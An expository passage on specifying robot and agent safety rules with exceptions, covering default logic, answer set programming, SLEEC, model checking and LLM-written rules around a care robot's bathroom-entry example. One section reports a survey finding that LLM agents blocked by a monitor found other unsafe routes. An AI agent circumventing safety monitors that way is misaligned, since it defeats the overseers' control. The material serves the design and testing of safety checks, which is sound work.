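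In the simulation that Vilchis-Medina and colleagues describe in detail, the robot completed its first transect. During the second, the precision of its position fell below the threshold. The program derived `¬localized`, cancelled the transect and sent the robot back to its home point. Reasoning and planning together took less than a tenth of a second per cycle. Raising the number of transects from two to ten increased the number of logical steps in proportion but hardly changed the time. Increasing the number of positions to as many as 32 did not slow the default reasoning.

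These results show that default logic is fast enough for choosing goals on a robot with a modest rule set. They come only from simulation, and Vilchis-Medina and colleagues did not compare the robot with one that used another method. The fourth step also checks only one action at a time. A plan can begin with a harmless dive and still leave too little battery for the return, unless the energy rule accounts for the whole journey.

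#### Where the robot's rules need care

The positioning pair has the same form as the short bathroom version, which implied a carer without evidence. Suppose the record shows that no USBL signal has ever arrived but contains nothing about GPS. The default yields `localized`, and the conditional, read backwards, then yields `gps_was_captured`, a satellite fix that nothing in the record supports. In practice the program reads both values on every cycle, and it runs in Python and Prolog, which normally applies rules only forwards. Moving the rules to a full default logic solver, or letting a sensor reading go missing, would remove that protection.

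The energy rule needs a companion. Vilchis-Medina and colleagues give these two lines:

```
next_action(a) : dosafe(a) / dosafe(a)
next_action(X) ∧ ¬enough_energy(X) → dosafe(go_boat)
```

If the battery is too low for a planned dive, the second line orders the robot back to the boat. But nothing contradicts `dosafe(dive)`, so the default adds that order too. For one of the safety sensors, the team cancelled the normal response with a separate negative conditional, and the dive needs the same treatment:

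```
next_action(X) ∧ ¬enough_energy(X) → ¬dosafe(X)
```

The two conditionals still contradict each other if the planned action is `go_boat` and the battery is too low for it, and every sentence then follows from them. The author has to exclude `go_boat` from the new line and decide what a robot should do when it cannot reach the boat.

An exception written for one sensor can also affect another unintentionally. By default, the robot shuts down when any safety sensor fails. If it should surface instead when a leak detector fails, one conditional cancels `dosafe(shut_down)` and another orders it to surface. If a temperature sensor fails at the same time, the cancellation also blocks the shutdown for that sensor, because the shutdown order does not record which fault prompted it.

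Vilchis-Medina and colleagues preferred default logic to answer set programming because, in their view, the latter has difficulty choosing among answer sets or comparing them by a criterion the user sets. They also knew of no answer set method for selecting a robot's goals. The first objection is weak, since asprin compares answer sets in just this way. Their reference for answer set programming is in fact an article about application service provision, a form of outsourcing with the same abbreviation. For the positioning rule, a translation is short:

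```
localized  :- not -localized.
-localized :- -usbl_was_captured, -gps_was_captured.
```

It gives the same verdict from a complete record and cannot invent a GPS signal.

The team next wanted to let biologists change the rules during a mission. Default logic makes changes easy to type, but a biologist could add a rule that contradicts an existing one, so the robot would need to test each change before using it.

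### Driving and industry

AUTO-DISCERN, a 2021 project by Gopal Gupta's group at the University of Texas at Dallas, applies s(CASP) to driving. Machine learning identifies the lanes, signs and other road users, and the rules then determine whether the car brakes, steers or keeps going. Its developers argue that machine learning suits perception but that driving decisions are better made by explicit reasoning that a person can follow. They expect the decisions to be correct if the rules and the inputs are correct. However, if the vision system misses a cyclist, a rule with `not cyclist_ahead` in its body will apply as if the road were clear.

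An earlier program, USA-Advisor, used answer set programming to plan valve and switch settings for the Space Shuttle's small steering thrusters. Researchers at Texas Tech University and the contractor United Space Alliance built it around 2001. Flight controllers had prepared procedures for single faults, but there were too many possible combinations of faults to cover in advance. The program modelled the plumbing and wiring, and searched for a sequence of operations that still allowed a manoeuvre after several parts had failed.

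Industrial users have mostly used answer set programming for tasks with many interacting requirements. Siemens has used it to configure equipment for railway safety systems, where each control unit can serve only a few sensors and track sections. At the Italian port of Gioia Tauro, a program based on DLV assembled teams of workers with the right skills while respecting limits on their hours. These uses answer Grosof's remark for answer set programming. They differ from a safety monitor, however, because an engineer can inspect a configuration before anyone builds it and a manager can correct a rota, while a robot at the bathroom door acts on the result within seconds.

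### Rule languages for AI agents

The software that guards AI agents comes mostly from another tradition. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of how people specify, verify and enforce safety rules for agents built on language models. They define a safety property as a formula of temporal logic, which extends classical logic with operators for time, and test it against the agent's plan, a finite sequence of actions. With G for "at every step", the bathroom rule becomes:

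```
G ( occupied ∧ ¬(fallen ∧ ¬carer) → ¬enter )
```

As in classical logic, the author has to list every exception inside the formula. What temporal logic adds is control over the order of events. An example from the survey is that an agent must authenticate before it reads any data. A robot might similarly have to knock before it enters:

```
¬enter W knocked
```

The operator W, "weak until", means that the left side stays true until the right side becomes true, or forever if the right side never does.

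An author can combine the two kinds of language. An answer set program determines at each step whether `forbidden` holds, and the temporal rule `G (forbidden → ¬enter)` checks the plan against the result. The author can then add exceptions to the program without changing the temporal rule.

The three enforcement systems that Dantas and colleagues searched for by name use none of the four exception logics. An AgentSpec rule consists of a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. AgentGuard observes an agent and uses model checking to estimate the probability that it will fail. VeriGuard has a language model write policy code and then tries to prove that the code meets its specification. Cedar uses none of the four logics either, apart from its built-in default denial. The survey is weaker evidence about the field as a whole. None of its eight main search phrases mentioned defaults,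 non-monotonic reasoning or answer sets, so it could easily have missed an agent monitor written in clingo.

Developers explain their choice of tool by its strengths. AWS chose Cedar partly for its solver checks. Vilchis-Medina and colleagues write that people in robotics generally use model checking to verify properties of a system's design, and that planners based on temporal logic do not capture non-monotonic reasoning. None of these reasons is an objection to default negation for writing exceptions.

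Dantas and colleagues consider specification the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated plain English into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. An exception language could reduce how much text a person has to check after each change, but a translator could also wrongly choose between `not fallen` and `-fallen`. Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) built a benchmark for translation into Catala in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, because encoding the law by hand is still laborious.

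Monitoring an agent while it runs is the most mature form of enforcement in the survey. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by 65.37%. But its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences, much like the underwater robot's check of its next action.

Blocking unsafe actions also does not ensure that an agent completes its tasks. Dantas and colleagues therefore emphasise the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking the safety property. In a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. The survey calls this loss the verifier tax.

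That finding comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty. The measure is still useful for the bathroom rule. A robot that never enters an occupied bathroom always obeys the ban, but it fails every task in which somebody has fallen and is alone, so a test of the rule has to count those failures too.

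## From ordinary demands to tested rules

Such a test needs a list of situations and the right verdict for each, and the people who live with the robot have to supply the verdicts. They rarely speak in lists. A resident is more likely to say, "It must never come into the bathroom when I'm in there." An author can turn that sentence into a tested rule by repeating a few steps:

1. Name the conditions in the sentence and find out how the robot can detect each one.
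2. Describe concrete situations to the resident and ask what the robot should do.
3. Record each situation as a set of facts, together with her verdict.
4. Write or change the rule.
5. Run all the recorded cases. If one fails, return to step 4. If somebody thinks of a new situation, return to step 2.

Even the first step requires a conversation with the resident, because the sensor detects that somebody is in the bathroom but not who it is. If she wants her guests to have the same privacy, `occupied` is the right condition. Otherwise the robot needs a way to recognise her.

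### An invitation into the bathroom

Cases 1 to 3 of the running example go into the record with their old verdicts. If the author simply asks for further exceptions, the resident may well say that there are none. Questions about particular moments are easier to answer:

| Case | Situation | Facts besides `occupied` | Her verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | You call the robot in to bring a towel | `invited` | not forbidden |
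| 5 | Your carer is helping you wash, and you call for a towel | `invited`, `carer` | not forbidden |
| 6 | You call it, then tell it not to bother | `invited`, `sent_away` | forbidden |
| 7 | You tell it to go away, and then you fall | `fallen`, `sent_away` | not forbidden |

The author starts from the two-line answer set program and adds a line for the invitation and another for the dismissal:

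```
exception :- invited.
forbidden :- occupied, sent_away.
```

Cases 1 to 6 pass, but case 7 fails. The fall suspends the original ban, but the second new line is a separate ban without exceptions, so the robot stays outside. The author deletes both lines and attaches the dismissal to the invitation:

```
exception :- invited, not sent_away.
```

All seven cases now pass. The author can also look for situations nobody has mentioned by running the old and new programs on all 32 combinations of the five atoms and listing the differences. Three verdicts change, two of them in cases 4 and 5. In the third, the resident has fallen, a carer is with her, and she calls the robot in. She says it should come, and this becomes case 8.

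In the next question, the order of events in case 7 is reversed, so the resident falls and then tells the robot to go away because she only slipped. The facts are again `fallen` and `sent_away`, but this time she wants it to stay out. No rule can give two verdicts on the same facts, so a condition is missing. The author adds `refuses`, which means she has turned down help since the fall, and records `fallen`, `sent_away` and `refuses` as case 9, with the verdict "forbidden".

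There are two obvious ways to change the fall rule:

```
exception :- fallen, not carer, assents.
exception :- fallen, not carer, not refuses.
```

The first version lets the robot enter only with the resident's agreement, which looks more respectful. But cases 2 and 7 now fail, because neither record contains an agreement and an unconscious person cannot give one. The second version passes all nine cases.

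The line about invitations could not have changed the results of cases 1 to 3, because none of them contains `invited`. The edit to the fall rule could have changed them, and so could a new line that depends only on old atoms or on the absence of new ones. Rerunning every case is faster than working out which ones a change could affect.

The recorded verdicts should also cover more than entry. Suppose somebody wrote `phone_family :- exception.` when every exception was an emergency. If wanting a towel later became an exception too, the robot would phone the family whenever the resident wanted one. A test that checks only `forbidden` would miss this.

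### Unless clauses in SLEEC

SLEEC is a rule language for people who do not program. Its name stands for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements that it expresses. Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, designed its syntax together with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, who strongly preferred "unless" clauses to alternatives such as if-then-else. The original bathroom rule might read:

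```
when AtDoor and occupied then not Enter within 5 minutes
  unless fallen then Enter within 2 minutes
  unless carer then not Enter within 5 minutes
```

Capitalised names are events, and the others are measures, which the robot can look up at any time. If several `unless` conditions are true, the last one takes precedence, which gives the intended result in the three original cases. A measure always returns a value, so the language has no equivalent of a missing fact.

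SLEEC also does not accept "never". A ban needs a time limit, because a ban without one would disable the action permanently. Here the five minutes start again each time the robot reaches the door. The experts who tried the language had to replace phrases such as "in a few minutes" with exact times.

An `unless` clause without a `then` cancels the rule and puts nothing in its place. Suppose the author adds `unless invited` at the end. If the resident falls while alone and calls the robot, the last true condition is `invited`, so the robot may enter but no longer has to. Writing `unless invited then Enter within 2 minutes` restores the duty.

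*SLEECinFRET* (Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard, 2026) adds SLEEC rules to FRET, NASA's software for managing requirements, but interprets the `unless` clauses differently. It translates a rule with n `unless` clauses into n + 1 requirements without exceptions, and a later clause applies only if all earlier conditions are true. The invitation therefore lets the robot in only if the resident has fallen and a carer is there. If she just wants a towel, the ban remains. Running case 4 on a tool shows which interpretation it uses.

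### Conflicting and redundant rules

Yaman and colleagues check rules with FDR, a model checker (a program that explores all the ways a system can behave). Their software first translates each rule into a process in tock-CSP, a notation for sequences of events in which the event tock marks the passing of one unit of time.

FDR looks for a conflict by running two rules side by side. An event that appears in both rules can occur only if both allow it. The rules conflict if they reach a point where nothing can happen or only time can pass. For example, one rule for a firefighting drone requires it to go home within a minute when its battery is critical and the air is below 25°C. Another forbids it to go home for five minutes after it sounds its alarm. In FDR's counterexample, the battery becomes critical and the alarm sounds 13 seconds later. After another 47 seconds, the first rule requires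 the drone to go home while the second still forbids it.

A rule is redundant if another rule already forbids everything it forbids. For example, a rule that the drone must sound an alarm when filming near a person is redundant if another rule requires the alarm within two seconds.

Five experts in law, ethics, psychology and engineering wrote rules for the drone and for a robot that helps people dress. The researchers added some of their own to use more of the language's features.

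| | Firefighting drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules by the experts | 13 | 14 |
| Rules added by the researchers | 4 | 7 |
| Conflicting pairs | 8 | 3 |
| Redundant pairs | 22 | 6 |
| Rules left after revision | 9 | 16 |
| Rules checked against the robot's design | 2 | 5 |
| Rules the design violated | 1 | 1 |

The experts confirmed that every reported conflict and redundancy was real. The dressing robot's conflicts arose because different people had written the same rule with different names for the robot's abilities, so more care in the first step would have prevented them. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a partial remedy, in which a language model suggests how the abilities are related and the experts discard the wrong suggestions.

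The design of the dressing robot failed because two of its deadlines conflicted. After an abandoned attempt at dressing, one rule gives the user two minutes to agree to another try before the robot calls for support. Another requires a call within one minute of a fall. If a fall and an abandoned attempt happen together, the robot cannot follow both rules. An expert agreed to relax the one-minute deadline, so someone who has fallen may wait longer for help. *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) mentions an alternative that keeps the one-minute deadline by treating a call about a fall and a call about dressing as different events.

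The checks are fast enough for rule sets of this size. The dressing robot's 21 rules form 210 pairs, but only the 49 pairs that share an ability need checking. With the original deadlines, the checks took at most 38 minutes. When the team made every deadline eight times longer, the redundancy check on the 49 pairs did not finish within six hours, because the model checker follows each unit of time separately.

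### Rules that are too weak or too strict

Three rules can conflict even if any two of them are compatible, so checking them in pairs will miss the conflict. LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool from the University of Toronto, translates the whole rule set into a form of first-order logic and checks all the rules together. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) report in *LEGOS-SLEEC* that eight people, including a doctor, a lawyer and a philosopher, wrote 233 rules, and that the tool helped identify 40 problems in them.

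Besides conflicts and redundancies, the tool can check for two faults if the author provides extra input. She can list concerns, which are things that must not happen, and the tool checks whether a robot could obey every rule and still cause one. She can also list the robot's purposes, and the tool checks whether the rules prevent the robot from fulfilling them.

The second check found the same mistake as in the first draft of the fall rule with `assents`. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a care robot that had to call for emergency support within four minutes of finding somebody on the floor. An `unless` clause instead banned the call for those four minutes if `not humanAssents` was true.

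An unresponsive person cannot assent, so the robot could never call for help when the person needed it most. The condition `not humanAssents` covers both refusal and silence. Strong negation and default negation would distinguish the two, but SLEEC lacks this distinction. The repair therefore adds a second measure and blocks the call only if the person does not assent and `userResponsive` is true. The robot then needs a new way to check for responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and listening for a reply.

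The rule also conflicted with a duty to call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the alarm sounds soon after a fall, the ban on calling can outlast those two minutes. Shortening the ban to one minute resolves the conflict. In *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)*, the University of Toronto's fuller rule set for the same robot, the stakeholders dealt with a conflict by adding an event for asking whether to call for help.

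Some conflicts arise only when circumstances change during a task. In an example from *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), a system is already tracking a patient outdoors when a new consent setting forbids it. Continuing would violate the setting, but stopping would leave the patient's vital signs unmonitored. The bathroom cases all start with the robot outside, so the rule author should also ask what the robot should do if the resident sends it away after it has come in.

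SLEECinFRET tests whether any robot could obey the rules in every situation. Mirani and colleagues give the example of a care-home robot that must not open a window when it is freezing. A second rule requires it to open the window when the resident asks, unless she is undressed. The robot can usually follow both rules, but not if the resident is dressed and asks when it is freezing. They repair the second rule by limiting it to requests made when it is not freezing.

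The tool also generated 13 test cases from this example. Such tests are useful for checking whether a robot obeys its rules, but they cannot replace the resident's verdicts. If an author forgot to include an exception for a fall, tests generated from her rule would require the robot to stay outside while somebody lay on the floor.

Calinescu and colleagues do not settle when a set of exceptions is sufficient, and they call for formal criteria for when to stop looking for more. Until such criteria exist, people must be able to add cases to the list after the robot is deployed.

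### Rules written by language models

Writing rules by hand takes time, and Amazon already uses a language model to turn plain English into Cedar. Lorenzo and colleagues measured how well models translate French law into Catala, a language with exceptions. They used provisions that lawyers and programmers had already translated: 416 for training, 86 for validation and 89 for testing. Each model received a provision's text and its variable declarations, and had to write the code.

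| Model | Preparation | CodeBLEU | Valid syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no examples | 2.3 | 2.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 example | 39.7 | 46.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 examples | 52.2 | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | fine-tuned | 47.3 | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | fine-tuned | 61.2 | 93.3% |

Fine-tuning here means further training on the 416 provisions. CodeBLEU measures, on a scale up to 100, how closely the code resembles the human translation in wording, structure and the flow of values between variables. The scores of the best two entries, the fine-tuned model and GPT-4.1, have margins of error of five to six points, so the fine-tuned model's lead is uncertain.

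Neither measure shows what the code computes. In one provision, a model wrote "up to and including 30 April" where the reference had "before 1 May", and lost points although the two are equivalent. In another, a model made a benefit rule run until the end of December 2023 instead of the end of September. The wrong date hardly affects the resemblance, but the rule would apply for three months too long. Lorenzo and colleagues had some unit tests, which check a program's results, but these covered whole programs rather than single provisions, so they left using them for later work.

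The benchmark does not score exceptions separately. In one of four outputs the team examined closely, the model left out a clause of the law beginning "except in the case of". It also tried to put everything into one condition and added a date that was not in the text. This code was invalid, so a compiler would have rejected it. If a model omits an exception from otherwise valid code, only a test case or a careful reader will catch the mistake.

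The models in this benchmark are now several generations old, so newer ones probably write better Catala. A higher CodeBLEU score would still not show that they handle exceptions correctly.

*Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025) tested 14 models on reading answer set programs rather than writing them. The models had to decide whether an atom follows from a program, check a proposed answer set, or compute one. The programs included both default and strong negation. The models struggled to compute answer sets, and their performance dropped significantly on all three tasks when the programs came from real use. A robot doesn't need a language model to compute answer sets, because a solver does this exactly. But a model that can't work out what a program implies can't reliably check its own drafts, so a solver should run them. *ASP-Bench* (2026) covers the translation of natural language into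 logic programs.

The recorded cases provide a direct test of such a translation, as long as some of the records are incomplete. Suppose a model translates "no carer is there" as `-carer`:

```
exception :- fallen, -carer.
```

If the test record contains `-carer`, this rule and the correct one with `not carer` give the same verdict. Case 2 exposes the mistake because its record omits the carer. Every negated condition therefore needs at least three test cases: one where the fact is known to be true, one where it is known to be false, and one where it is missing.

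Language models can also help people repair rules. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Yaman and Calinescu (2025) gave a model the SLEEC rules, a description of the robot and FDR's counterexample. The model explained the conflict in plain English and suggested two repairs. Two small groups of experts each had 25 minutes to fix four faults. With the model's help, both groups fixed all four, one of them in half the time. Without it, both had fixed two when time ran out.

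The result is encouraging, but both groups used the model on their first task and worked without it on their second, so tiredness may explain part of the difference. Some participants also had trouble with syntax. A repair that removes a conflict may still give the wrong verdict, so the author has to test it on the recorded cases, as she would her own edits.

### Replacing one group of rules with another

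People also change rules just to tidy them. Suppose two authors have each written a line about alerting the family:

```
alert :- fallen, carer.
alert :- fallen, not carer.
```

A third person replaces both with `alert :- fallen.` The two versions mean the same in classical logic, and on their own they give the same result for every record of falls and carers. But another part of the program may contain `carer :- alert.`, because an alert brings a carer. The single line then derives an alert and a carer from a fall, while the original pair leaves the program with no answer set. If we guess that a carer is there, only the first line remains. It requires a carer, but a carer can only be derived from an alert, so neither is derived and the guess fails. If we guess that no carer is there, the second line produces an alert, which produces a carer and contradicts the guess.

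Two groups of rules are strongly equivalent if either can replace the other in any program without changing its answer sets. Vladimir Lifschitz, David Pearce and Agustín Valverde showed in 2001 that this can be checked without trying every program. A later form of their test uses pairs of sets of atoms, X and Y, where Y contains all of X. A pair passes if Y satisfies the rules as classical conditionals and X satisfies their reduct, formed with Y as the guess. Two groups are strongly equivalent exactly when the same pairs pass for both.

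The alert rules have three atoms, which give 27 pairs, and one of these pairs distinguishes the original two lines from the single line. Let X contain only `fallen`, and let Y contain `fallen`, `carer` and `alert`. For the original two lines, the reduct is `alert :- fallen, carer.` X satisfies it because X does not contain `carer`, so the pair passes. For the single line, the reduct is `alert :- fallen.`, which X violates, so the pair fails. For larger groups of rules, a SAT solver can search for a pair that passes for only one of the two groups being compared.

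Some deletions are safe in any program. If the rules include `exception :- fallen, not carer.`, an author can remove `exception :- fallen, night, not carer.`, because the first rule applies whenever the second does. It isn't safe to remove `not exception` from a ban, even if no rule produces `exception` yet. The current verdicts would stay the same, but an exception added later would have no effect on the ban.

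### Reading a verdict as a tree

When a case fails, the author has to find out why, and the resident may want to know too. The solver s(CASP) can print a justification tree, which shows the rules and facts behind an answer. If the author supplies an English phrase for each atom, the tree for case 2 looks roughly like this:

```
entry is not forbidden, because
    an exception applies, because
        the occupant has fallen, and
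        there is no evidence that a carer is with her, and
        there is no evidence that she has refused help
```

The resident can see which exception applied without reading the program, and she can also spot a false fact. If her carer was standing beside her at the time, the rule worked as intended but the robot's information was wrong. In *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2026) separate these sources of error for legal rules: people interpret a norm, establish the facts of a case, and only then assess the case against the norm. Their language, eFLINT, automates the assessment and has a special notation for test scenarios, though they consider it unsuitable for legal experts to write in.

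A tree for a ban has to show that every exception failed. For case 1 it would be roughly:

```
entry is forbidden, because
    somebody is in the bathroom, and
    there is no evidence that an exception applies, because
        there is no evidence that the occupant has fallen, and
        there is no evidence that she has invited the robot
```

The last two lines contain all the program's exceptions. Neither covers fire, so the author can ask the resident what the robot should do if a fire breaks out while she is in the bath, and record her answer as case 10.
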